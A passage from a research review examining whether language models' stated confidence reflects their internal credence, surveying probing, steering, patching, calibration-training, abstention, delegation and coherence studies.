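Cutting the direct connection to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, but so did cutting a connection to an irrelevant token, so the direct connection had no specific effect. The order of the layers suggests that the network gathers information from the answer, stores it at the line break and reads it from there to produce the rating. With the longer prompt, cutting the connection to the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information also passed through the hundred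 or more tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues regard storage and retrieval as the main route to the rating but probably not the only one.

The stored signal contains more than the answer's token probability. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Intervening at the token just before the answer, where the activations determine the answer's first token, did not affect the ratings. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question through a computation distinct from the one that produces the answer. They found a similar pattern on mathematics and exam questions and in two other models.

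Stated confidence can therefore come from an internal evaluation that exists before anyone asks for a rating. This favours the view that the model reports a belief over the view that it applies a rule to the text only when it has to report. But it is unclear whether the evaluation is the model's credence. The network makes it after completing the answer, so it can't have guided the choice of answer. It would count as credence only if it guided later choices, such as whether to abstain.

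The researchers also supplied the answer as text, which produces the same activations as if the model had written it. The model would presumably use the same process to evaluate anyone else's answer, which fits the finding that models judge other models' answers about as well as their own.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar describe a looser link in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They fitted one probe to a model's accuracy on each question, in some cases measured over 50 attempts, and another to the confidence it stated. In the version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions and the confidence probe up to 85%. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights, which is 1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite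 ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. This is close to chance, since two random directions in the model's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 or −0.02.

Miao and Ungar infer that the model holds good information about its chance of being right but fails to use it when it states its confidence. The angle alone doesn't establish this, because perpendicular probes can give correlated readings. With Σ for the covariance of the activations, the two relevant quantities are

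$$\cos(w_1,w_2)=\frac{w_1\cdot w_2}{\|w_1\|\,\|w_2\|} \qquad \text{corr}(w_1\cdot h,\ w_2\cdot h)=\frac{w_1^\top\Sigma\,w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top\Sigma\,w_1)(w_2^\top\Sigma\,w_2)}}$$

Probes with perpendicular directions can still give correlated readings. For example, if one probe reads only the first number in the activations and the other reads only the second, their readings will have a correlation of 0.8 across questions if the two numbers do. But because the directions are perpendicular, an experimenter could move the activations along one without changing the other probe's reading.

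The angle between the confidence and accuracy directions also depends on the prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar calculated each direction as a difference between averages, as in steering. When the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, the cosine between the two directions reached 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this effect "reasoning contamination".

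RLCR also has the model solve the problem and rate its confidence in one response, so this result could mean calibration training starts at a disadvantage. But opposed directions do not imply that the model gives higher ratings to wrong answers. Damani and colleagues started from the same Qwen model, and its stated confidence before training had an AUROC of 0.54, slightly better than chance.

Kumaran and colleagues trace stated confidence to an evaluation of the answer, while Miao and Ungar find it almost unrelated to the model's information about accuracy. These findings may be compatible because the measurements come from different moments. Miao and Ungar took their activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written an answer and so before the evaluation at the line break could exist. They report that activations from the end of the answer gave similar steering vectors,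 but the angle between accuracy and confidence could still differ there.

The two studies also test different things. Steering and patching at the line break identify what the rating depends on, whether or not the rating is accurate. A network could store an evaluation, retrieve it faithfully and still have better information about accuracy elsewhere. The models differ too. Gemma's ratings were fairly well calibrated, while the confidence stated by Miao and Ungar's smaller models was only weakly related to their accuracy. Measuring the angle at the line break in Gemma would test more directly whether the two accounts are compatible.

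### Components that raise stated confidence

Part of the mismatch may come from components that push stated confidence up. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for such components in two instruction-trained models with 3 billion parameters each, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. When a model answered a question wrongly, they replaced its answer with the correct one before it rated its confidence. They measured confidence as the average score of the tokens for six high numbers minus the average for six low ones.

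They then estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference between the two versions. The 3,000 most important connections made up less than 0.6% of the total, but removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. Most of the individually important components were in the middle and late layers, and largely the same ones mattered for different sets of questions.

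Zhao and colleagues interpret these components as a circuit that inflates confidence, but their choice of cases allows another interpretation. They selected wrong answers for which substituting the correct answer sharply lowered the model's confidence. A model that firmly believes its wrong answer should show the same drop, because the correct answer contradicts its belief. Some of the components may therefore faithfully convey a mistaken belief, at least on these questions.

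Intervening on ten components improved calibration on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Steering lowered the Qwen model's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 and its Brier score from 0.430 to 0.130. Replacing the components' activations with fixed averages lowered the Llama model's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. A model that was right on 20% of questions and always stated 20% would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16, so the Llama figures don't establish that that model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

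Calibration training could make a similar adjustment. Weakening a few components that raise confidence on every question would remove much of the overconfidence, and the model would not need to use its credence or learn any cue. This change would resemble the switch from a constant 95% to a constant 65% in the earlier worked example.

### A direction that serves several tasks

Belief-tracking requires a state that follows the model's uncertainty about each answer and that different kinds of report can use, not just a general adjustment. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* presents evidence for such a state in a model that the researchers did not train. They found directions in the activations that correlated with uncertainty across the options of multiple-choice questions. The same directions generalized to other datasets, to stated confidence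 and to decisions about whether to delegate a question, and steering along them changed how often the model delegated.

Removing the directions had a weaker and less consistent effect. The paper concludes that they are enough to influence delegation but that the network doesn't depend on them alone. These results support belief-tracking more strongly than an accuracy probe does, because the researchers derived the directions from the model's uncertainty over its own answers rather than from correctness labels, and because steering along them changed the model's delegation choices. But a signal of general difficulty would also correlate with uncertainty on many datasets and could affect both reports and delegation.

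### Comparing a model before and after training

If such a state exists before training, the training might only have to connect it to the confidence the model reports. This is the hypothesis of *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, which follows Llama 3.1 8B from the pretrained model through instruction training and further fine-tuning. In one of the two tasks, the researchers compared the model's stated confidence with its uncertainty over the answer options in a separate run. In the other, the Delegate Game, the model either answered a question or deferred.

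An earlier paper, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), used a Delegate Game designed to discourage models from judging difficulty by surface cues. After controlling for such cues, the researchers found that most models' decisions in the game were more closely related to their uncertainty over the answers than their self-reported confidence was.

Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence already agreed with its uncertainty more than chance, and each kind of training improved the agreement. This included fine-tuning on the Delegate Game, where the only labels were "answer" and "delegate". Those labels contain no numbers, so the model could not have learned from them which number to write for which topic. The result is consistent with the model learning to use a shared signal in both tasks.

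The transfer from delegating to rating confidence contrasts with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that training a model to rate its confidence didn't help it compare its confidence on two questions, and training it to compare didn't help it rate. Delegating and rating both concern a single question, whereas comparing requires the model to make and hold two estimates, so transfer may depend on how similar the tasks are. A shared cue could also produce transfer. For example, a model that learned to delegate questions about obscure people might also state low confidence when answering them.

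The study also found that, after training, the activations at the point where the model reports its confidence contained more information about its uncertainty over the answers, and the activation directions for stated confidence and answer certainty were aligned. This does not necessarily contradict Miao and Ungar, because a model can be certain and wrong, and they measured accuracy rather than uncertainty over answers.

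Interventions on the relevant directions changed the confidence reports but left accuracy largely the same, so the directions have a causal role in reporting. Stable accuracy does not show whether they carry the credence, because an intervention late in the network could change the reported number after the credence has had its effect. If the directions do carry the credence, the same intervention should also change whether the model delegates.

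The study's main strength is its comparison with uncertainty over answers, because agreement with correctness labels alone would be weak evidence about belief. How far the study applies to correctness-trained models depends on where the delegation labels came from. Labels based on the model's own uncertainty would train it to report that uncertainty directly, but with labels based on right and wrong answers, it could use other cues.

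### A sharper mapping in the late layers

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues did train on correctness, so their work is closer to the case at issue. Their reward is 2*r* − *r*² for a right answer and −*r*² for a wrong one, where *r* is the stated confidence. This is exactly the RLCR reward, since 1 − (1 − *r*)² = 2*r* − *r*².

Along with the large fall in ECE described earlier, the Brier score improved from 0.504 to 0.166. In a further evaluation on five sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with confidence above 50% fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. Supervised fine-tuning on confidence labels, one of the comparison methods, lowered that share to between 7% and 9% but also reduced the number of correct answers.

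To find where training had changed the model's behaviour, Guo and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and trained models' token probabilities at every position in a response. This divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical. It was concentrated at the confidence digit, and the probabilities in the reasoning and surrounding text changed little.

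Guo and colleagues also compared the activations at that digit, layer by layer, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how similarly two networks arrange the same examples, and equals 1 if the patterns are identical. It stayed close to 1 in every layer. They separately trained the model to insert a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. After that training, CKA fell progressively in the late layers, although the weights had changed by a broadly similar amount. CKA can therefore detect the effects of such training, and confidence training affected it much less.

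However, CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, so a new signal that occupied a small part of the activations could change the digit and leave CKA close to 1.

Another method, the logit lens, applies the network's final conversion into token scores to activations from earlier layers, which roughly shows which confidence digit would score highest at each layer. In the original model, high digits scored highest by the last layer whether the answer was right or wrong. After training, the late layers lowered the digit for many wrong answers, and the digits for right answers no longer clustered at the maximum. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened an existing structure related to confidence and improved how the model turns it into a number.

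This is good evidence that training changed the model's stated confidence more than its credence, at least as far as its reasoning and answers show that credence. But belief-tracking and output matching would both produce this pattern. A new rule based on topics or famous names would also change mainly the confidence digit, and the late layers could apply it using information the network already had. The existing structure might represent difficulty or familiarity rather than credence in the answer.

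Guo and colleagues also tried patching, but they call the results suggestive because the intervention changed only a single token's state. If their model stores its confidence at an earlier position, as Gemma does, patching only the digit's state would miss much of the process.

Another reason for caution is that, in Yax and colleagues' experiment, tracking accuracy on arithmetic seemed to require computations late in the network. A sharper mapping in the late layers could therefore reflect what the model has learned about how often it answers familiar questions correctly, as well as a better reading of its uncertainty.

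Other kinds of training seem to change the internal information itself. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) reports that linear probes predicted correctness from activations more accurately after models were trained to follow instructions or to express that they don't know. In the instruction-trained models, the most informative layer also came earlier. These models received no scoring-rule reward, so the result doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, but it weakens any general claim that training only translates a fixed internal signal into words. The improvement could mean that a model represents its uncertainty better, or only that it has learned more about which questions are hard.

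### What stated confidence leaves out after training

If calibration training taught a model to report everything its activations contain about correctness, a probe trained on those activations should predict correctness no better than the model's reported confidence does. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using a version of Qwen3-8B that they trained with DCPO, Ma and colleagues' method for rewarding reasoning and confidence separately.

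They trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones on about 4,000 mathematics problems, using the model's activations just before the final answer. They then tested it on 580 responses to 145 harder competition problems. The table compares the probe with the best of several other signals, including token probabilities and stated confidence.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best other signal | ECE, probe | ECE, best other signal |
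|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-8B, DCPO | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

After calibration training, the probe still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any other signal. The token probability of the whole response came second at 0.865, so the trained model's stated confidence ranked them no better than that. Stated confidence had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of any signal after isotonic regression, which relabels the reported confidences but keeps their order.

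The gap in AUROC means that the activations contained information about correctness that the stated confidence did not reflect. Given the earlier conditions for the best report, either the reporting computation couldn't access that information or training stopped before the model learned to use it. Neither explanation establishes what the report depends on. A faithful report of the credence would have a lower AUROC than the probe if the probe detected signs of error that didn't affect the credence, but so would a report based on an incomplete set of learned cues.

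The 580 responses also covered problems from two competition series, one much harder than the other. A signal that tracked which series a problem came from would have ranked many answers correctly, even if it contained no information about the particular solution. The other signals could also have reflected this difference, so it doesn't explain the probe's lead, but it makes an AUROC of 0.929 weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

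Sarfati and colleagues leave open whether calibration training improves or degrades the internal signal. The probe's AUROC was higher in the DCPO model than in the original, which suggests training did not destroy the signal. However, the two models produced different answers, and the problems used to fit the probe overlapped with those used in DCPO training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the confidence reward.

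### A forecaster with an unclear reward

Sarfati and colleagues mainly study Eternis-Forecaster 8B, another version of Qwen3-8B, which Eternis trained to forecast news events. The model reads retrieved articles, reasons, and gives an answer with a probability. The prompts in its dataset describe a reward of −(1 − *r*)² for a right answer and −1 − *r*² for a wrong one. This is the RLCR reward minus 1, so the model appears to be another example of calibration training.

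A prompt can describe a reward that the training doesn't use. Sarfati and colleagues describe the training only as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or similar to it, and mention no scoring term. They also list training with "calibration-aware rewards" as a next step. By contrast, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), which describes another forecaster based on Qwen3, proposes a reward that combines accuracy with an adapted Brier score. We therefore can't count the Eternis results as evidence about calibration training unless we know that the Eternis reward included a scoring term.

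The next table compares probes with stated confidence in this forecaster and in two general-purpose models from Zhipu AI, which the researchers left unchanged.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

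Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecaster's overconfidence is less a failure to know how reliable its forecasts are than a failure to report it. The results on the main test set support a weaker conclusion. The probe and the stated confidence ranked the forecasts equally well, so the probe's advantage was in how high or low it set its probabilities, which it had learned from correctness labels. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% came true 70% of the time, and those at 75% came true 44% of the time. Replacing the stated confidences with these success rates would remove much of the error without reading any activations.

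In the GLM models, the probes also ranked forecasts better. Some of that lead came from cases where the model had already revealed its answer or probability while reasoning. Without those cases, the lead in AUROC was still 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, though the confidence interval for GLM-4.7-Flash included zero.

Much of what the forecaster's probe detected may have been about the question rather than the answer. Probes that used only the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. They gave the same estimate for every answer to a question, so they couldn't have measured the model's belief in a particular answer. The forecaster was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the articles mentioned the correct answer and on 26% to 33% when they didn't, so the articles offered an obvious cue.

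To see what moved the forecasts, the researchers removed real articles one at a time or added a misleading one. Across 1,792 such changes, the sizes of the shifts in the probe's estimate and in stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.57, and the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time. In 107 cases, removing an article clearly changed the stated confidence but not the written reasoning, and the probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the stated confidence in 79% of them. The probe and the stated confidence therefore share some source of information that doesn't always appear in the reasoning. That source could be the model's credence, but every change to the articles also changed the cues that a separate reporting policy could use.

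A larger version of the forecaster stated almost the same confidence when the researchers made it answer without reasoning. The rank correlation between its average confidence on each question with and without reasoning was 0.90 on the main test set. But its answers with and without reasoning matched on only 67% of those questions. If the stated confidence reflected belief in a specific answer, we might expect it to change more often when the answer did. This stability suggests that the confidence depends mainly on the question, either through a learned estimate of difficulty or through the model's uncertainty over all the possible answers.

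## Whether stated confidence agrees with what the model does

If a model's stated confidence expresses its credence, it should fit the model's choices as well as its success rate. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs λ points and abstaining earns nothing. A model with credence *c* expects *c* − λ(1 − *c*) points from answering, so it should answer when

$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

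If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining to answer earns 0, a model that loses 1 point for a wrong answer should answer only if it is at least 50% sure. If the penalty is 9 points, it should be at least 90% sure. The same confidence should also influence whether the model passes a question to someone else, whether it revises an answer, and how it answers logically related questions.

A separate reporting policy can be accurate and still fail this test, because the reports may not explain the model's choices. In the earlier example, the reward favoured an accurate report of 30% on the 20 popular misconceptions, although the model's credence was 0.9. A model trained to give that report could write "30%" next to each answer and still submit all 20. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it would lose 8 points overall.

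### Inferring a belief from many choices

Interpretationist philosophers hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) measure how well such predictions work, but leave open whether interpretationism is right.

The study used three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. In each setting, every model was given 500 cases and asked for 16 responses per case. Some responses were probabilities and others were decisions, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet at given odds. The study's statistical model assumes that a single number *z*, the degree of belief, underlies all 16 responses. The researchers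 estimated *z* from the probability judgements and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse.

For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Stated probabilities were fairly good measurements of *z*, and adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. If a model's reports and choices came from different sources, predicting them should require two numbers, so this result is evidence against a separate reporting policy in these models.

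But a reporting rule and a credence would be hard to tell apart if both used the same evidence, such as a patient's age and medical history. The probabilities were also about patients and games, whereas calibration training is about the model's own answers.

### Penalties for wrong answers

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied the scoring rule at the start of this section to ten models, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The models answered nearly every question whatever the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%. With a penalty of 10 or more, it should have answered only when at least 91% sure, but its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence on only 26% of questions. Telling models to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference.

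This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model's reports don't guide its actions. As with the Llama model that almost never abstained, answering everything at every penalty shows almost nothing about how sure a model is. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's decision to answer may fit its true credence better than it fits its stated confidence. Looking at which answers a model withholds, as well as how many, avoids part of this problem.

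### Which answers a model withholds

Kumaran and colleagues had four models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, which gave a confidence for each answer. They then asked the same questions with that option. They predicted abstention from the earlier confidence, the question's difficulty, how closely retrieved documents matched the question, and ten measures of its meaning and topic. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the other features. This is good evidence that the models weren't abstaining just because a question looked hard, although ten measures can't capture every cue.

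In a later phase, the researchers told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold, and the models used their confidence to follow the instruction. Perhaps the models in the penalty experiment could also have applied a stated threshold, but didn't derive one from the penalty.

The "high confidence" direction behind this study's steering result, described earlier, may represent willingness to answer as well as belief in the answer. The researchers found it by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred answering over abstaining with questions on which it preferred answering only slightly.

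*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether stated confidence is more closely related to the answer being right or to the model standing by it. In the first phase, a model answered a question and then rated its confidence in a separate step, with no mention of abstaining in the prompt. In the second phase, the model saw its answer again and either committed to showing it to a user or replaced it with "I don't know".

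Kumaran measured how much higher each confidence signal's AUROC was for predicting the decision than for predicting correctness. Across four models without step-by-step reasoning and two question sets, the median gap was +0.13 for confidence stated in words, +0.20 for confidence stated as a number, and only +0.02 for token probability. In four reasoning models, the median gap for confidence in words was +0.16.

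A positive gap can arise even when stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 90% confidence for half its answers and 60% for the other half, and withholds every answer below 75%. Its confidence predicts its decisions with an AUROC of 1 but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, a gap of 0.30.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain, and tested what the remainder predicted. He also did the reverse, removing the part of token probability that stated confidence could explain. The table gives median AUROCs for confidence stated in words.

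| What remains | Predicting correctness | Predicting the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence without token probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability without stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The part of stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain predicted what the model would do, but not whether it was right. If stated confidence were only a noisy version of the evidence in the token probabilities, this part should have predicted neither. The result held when Kumaran also controlled for question difficulty.

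The activations fit this account. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at the line break after the answer predicted whether the model would later commit or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The model had not yet seen the request to make that decision. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. So most of the information about the decision appeared only once there was an answer to evaluate.

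To test causation, Kumaran took the direction that separates high from low stated confidence and removed the part it shared with token probability. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained even without steering. The experiment covered 200 questions in one model. It tested whether a direction derived from stated confidence affects the choice to abstain, but not whether the same steering changes both stated confidence and that choice.

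Kumaran calls the underlying state "commit-readiness" and concludes that stated confidence reflects it more than it reflects correctness. A report can therefore match an internal state even when that state is a poor estimate of truth. If the state is the model's credence, the reports come close to tracking belief, because they follow the state that governs the model's choice and are wrong where it is wrong. If the state is a general caution about giving users answers, the reports express a policy about when to answer.

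A higher penalty should make a model less willing to commit without making it less sure, so varying the penalty could show which of these its stated confidence follows. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, neither stated confidence nor decisions changed as penalties rose, so the results fit either possibility.

### Delegating and revising

A model that can delegate questions has a reason to consult its confidence, even if it isn't asked for a rating. In the Delegate Game from Christopher Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, a model first sees how a teammate did on similar questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximize the number the team gets right. A model that knows which questions it is likely to get wrong should delegate them.

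A model could also pass on questions that merely look hard, so Ackerman controlled for topic, type of answer, human ratings of difficulty, question length and the share of characters that aren't letters. Where token probabilities were available, he added the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. With these controls, the correlation between a model's decisions and its earlier correctness never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets. The decisions correlated more strongly with the spread of the model's earlier answer probabilities, at nearly 0.5 for the best model.

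Surface cues often predicted the decisions as well as these measures did. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Some models were also reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record.

Choices can also follow surface cues, so agreement between a model's stated confidence and its choices is weaker evidence that it is reporting its beliefs. If a model states low confidence about numerical questions and also delegates them, its report and its choice agree, but both may come from a mistaken rule about numbers. Tests of agreement therefore need the same controls as tests of accuracy.

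Comparing stated confidence with how a model reviews and revises its wrong answers holds correctness constant. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma 3 27B its own trivia answers, asked whether each was correct and then asked for a second answer. Among wrong answers, stated confidence from an earlier run predicted which ones the model would flag as errors, with an AUROC of 0.74. Token probability did no better than chance, at 0.48. The model then changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of those it had endorsed.

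Every answer in this comparison was wrong, so a confidence report that carried only information about correctness could not have distinguished between them. The report must have shared some other information with the model's later verdict. However, the verdict is also a report, and the model gave it before the second answer, so some answers may have changed only for consistency with the verdict.

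Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, show how strongly such text can influence a choice. They stopped reasoning models just before the end of their reasoning and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", keeping all the preceding text identical. The models then continued and chose whether to answer directly or call a search or retrieval tool.

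Across nine models and two tasks, the sentence expressing doubt led to more tool calls in every case, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. In two larger models, the difference was 53 to 70 points. The changes had little to do with the models' ability. Only 42% of the changed decisions were appropriate, meaning that the model answered questions it could solve unaided and called a tool for the rest. That was 2 points better than changing decisions at random.

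The poor targeting is partly built into the test. The researchers inserted the same sentence whether or not the model could solve the problem, so to do well, a model had to disregard it when it was wrong. The experiment shows that written confidence can cause a choice just by being in the text, though it doesn't measure the quality of models' own reports. If a model writes "30%" and then abstains in the same response, the number may have caused the abstention even if neither depended on the model's credence. Researchers comparing reports with choices should collect them in separate runs, as Kumaran did.

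### Logically related questions

A model's credences should also be consistent with one another. The classic argument for this is the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a model gives a claim 80% and its negation 40%, and treats these numbers as fair prices. It would pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and 40 cents for one that pays $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the model spends $1.20 to receive $1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) sets out Bruno de Finetti's theorem that probabilities are coherent exactly when no such set of bets exists.

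Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested coherence with two-step questions. An example would be "Where was the director of Fight Club born?" A model that can answer this should also be able to answer the easier question "Where was David Fincher born?", so its confidence in the easier one should be at least as high. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, confidence in the easier one was lower on 31% of questions.

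That figure is for answer concentration, measured by how often 16 sampled answers agreed. For stated confidence, the rate was only 4.9%, but that is because the model gave nearly everything a confidence close to 100%, which left little room for one answer to rank below another. None of the measures was well calibrated on the factual questions the researchers used to check calibration, though answer concentration came closest.

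The researchers also added up the model's stated confidences for different answers to the same question. The totals differed from 1 by about 5 on average, as if the model were nearly certain of about six incompatible answers. For RLCR models, the totals were close to 1 on familiar questions.

Some of the 31% may be coherent. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Ridley Scott directed *Fight Club* and is 90% sure that Scott was born in South Shields. It can coherently be only 60% sure where Fincher was born. The second question is easier for anyone who has the first step right, but for this model it contains a surprising fact and is about a different person. Matta and colleagues also note that the frequencies of sampled answers may not match the model's credences, in which case the fault lies in the measurement.

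Even real incoherence would not show that a model has no beliefs. People contradict themselves when the framing of a problem changes, and the probabilities they give often break the rules of probability, yet we still explain their actions by their beliefs. Smolin and Wilder make this comparison and treat each response as a noisy reading of a belief. They also find that beliefs shift while a model reasons, so answers sampled in separate runs may express different credences. Irrelevant text can add to the noise. According to *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), forecasts became more incoherent when the prompt included a remark about feeling optimistic.

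The pattern of the errors is more informative than their number. If a model has a single credence and expresses it noisily, its reports should be too high about as often as too low. If it instead bases its reports on how famous a name is, it should be overconfident whenever the harder question contains the more famous name. None of the studies above sorted the errors this way.

### The same tests after calibration training

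Almost all of these results come from released models that the researchers did not train with a calibration reward, so they describe the link between stated confidence and choice before such training. The reward could strengthen that link or break it. In Kumaran's experiments, part of stated confidence predicted the model's decisions but not its correctness, and a reward for matching correctness does not favor keeping that part.

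Two results mentioned earlier suggest that related training can strengthen the link between a model's stated confidence and its behavior. Park and colleagues' method improved a model's choices about when to say "I don't know", and the effects of training on delegation carried over to stated confidence.

The coherence results are less favourable. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* (Matta, Naphade and Zou) compared fine-tuning on the Brier score with a method that penalizes a model for being open to Dutch books. The second method produced more coherent confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, but this doesn't establish that Brier training left coherence unchanged. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) separated the effects of a calibration term and a Dutch-book penalty in small models. The calibration term alone cut the guaranteed profit from betting on a claim and its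 negation by a factor of about 2.4. The Dutch-book penalty produced the improvement in consistency between different ways of asking the same question.

If calibration training had taught those models to base every report on one credence, we would expect their answers to different wordings to converge as well. But Dragonevskiy measured the probability of an affirmative answer, not a number the model wrote. The largest model was coherent, but it was also almost certain of its answers to most questions, which makes agreement easy.

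Each test in this section can be used to compare a model before and after calibration training. Both versions of the model should judge the same fixed answers, so that a change in accuracy isn't mistaken for a change in confidence.

| Test | If the report reads the credence | If a separate policy produces the report |
|---|---|---|
| Commit or abstain | Confidence still predicts decisions among wrong answers | Confidence predicts correctness better and those decisions worse |
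| Rising penalty | The model withholds its least confident answers first | The order of withholding departs from stated confidence |
| Delegation | Confidence and delegation agree after controls for cues | Agreement largely disappears after those controls |
| Revision | Low confidence predicts which wrong answers the model changes | Low confidence marks likely errors that the model keeps |
| Related questions | Reports and bets contain the same inconsistencies | Reports become coherent while bets stay incoherent |

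Nudging is a control in all five. Researchers can replace the confidence number a model has written with a different one and measure how much its choice changes, which shows how much of any agreement comes from the text alone.

The comparison must also include the choices themselves. Suppose that after training a model states 30% confidence in the misconceptions and withholds those answers. The report and the choice agree, but if the model submitted the same answers before training, either its credence has fallen or it has become more cautious. Asking it to bet on those answers at several odds would help distinguish the two, because a fall in credence should lower the price it will pay for a bet even when nobody will see the answer.

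## Rewarding agreement with internal uncertainty instead of outcomes

Developers could also train a model to make its stated confidence match its internal confidence, instead of checking for a match afterwards. The reward would then include a term for internal confidence, which outcome-based rewards lack. Researchers call this goal faithful calibration and call calibration to accuracy factual calibration.

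Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measure faithful calibration for answers in ordinary prose. For a response that makes the assertions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, the score is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

Here dec is how decisive another language model judges the wording to be, from 0 to 1. The model's internal confidence, conf, is the share of 20 further sampled responses that agree with the assertion. For example, a model might write "David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, possibly in 1998". If the two assertions score 1 and 0.5 for decisiveness, and 95% and 70% of the samples agree with them, the gaps between dec and conf are 0.05 and 0.20, and *F* is 0.875. The film actually came out in 1999, but that doesn't affect the score.

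To score a model on a dataset, the researchers sort its responses into ten bins by internal confidence and average *F* over the bins with equal weight. If every bin contains responses, a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5, and one that always sounds 50% sure gets 0.75. The 16 models in the study averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 over ten datasets when the prompt did not mention uncertainty. With the best of five prompts for each dataset, they averaged 0.50 to 0.62, still below the 0.75 for always sounding 50% sure.

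A model might use phrases such as "perhaps" consistently, but with a different meaning from ours. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models by averaging the internal confidence behind each phrase. These averages were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. The phrases therefore had no stable meaning across datasets, even when defined by the models' own usage.

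### Methods that target accuracy

Liu, Yona and colleagues also tested whether methods for factual calibration make models more faithful. Temperature scaling adjusts a model's probabilities to fit results on held-out questions. SAR (Shifting Attention to Relevance) estimates uncertainty from token probabilities, giving more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. FaR (Fact-and-Reflection) prompts the model to list facts and reflect on them before stating its confidence. The table shows faithfulness scores averaged over four datasets.

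| Model | No method | Temperature scaling | SAR | FaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
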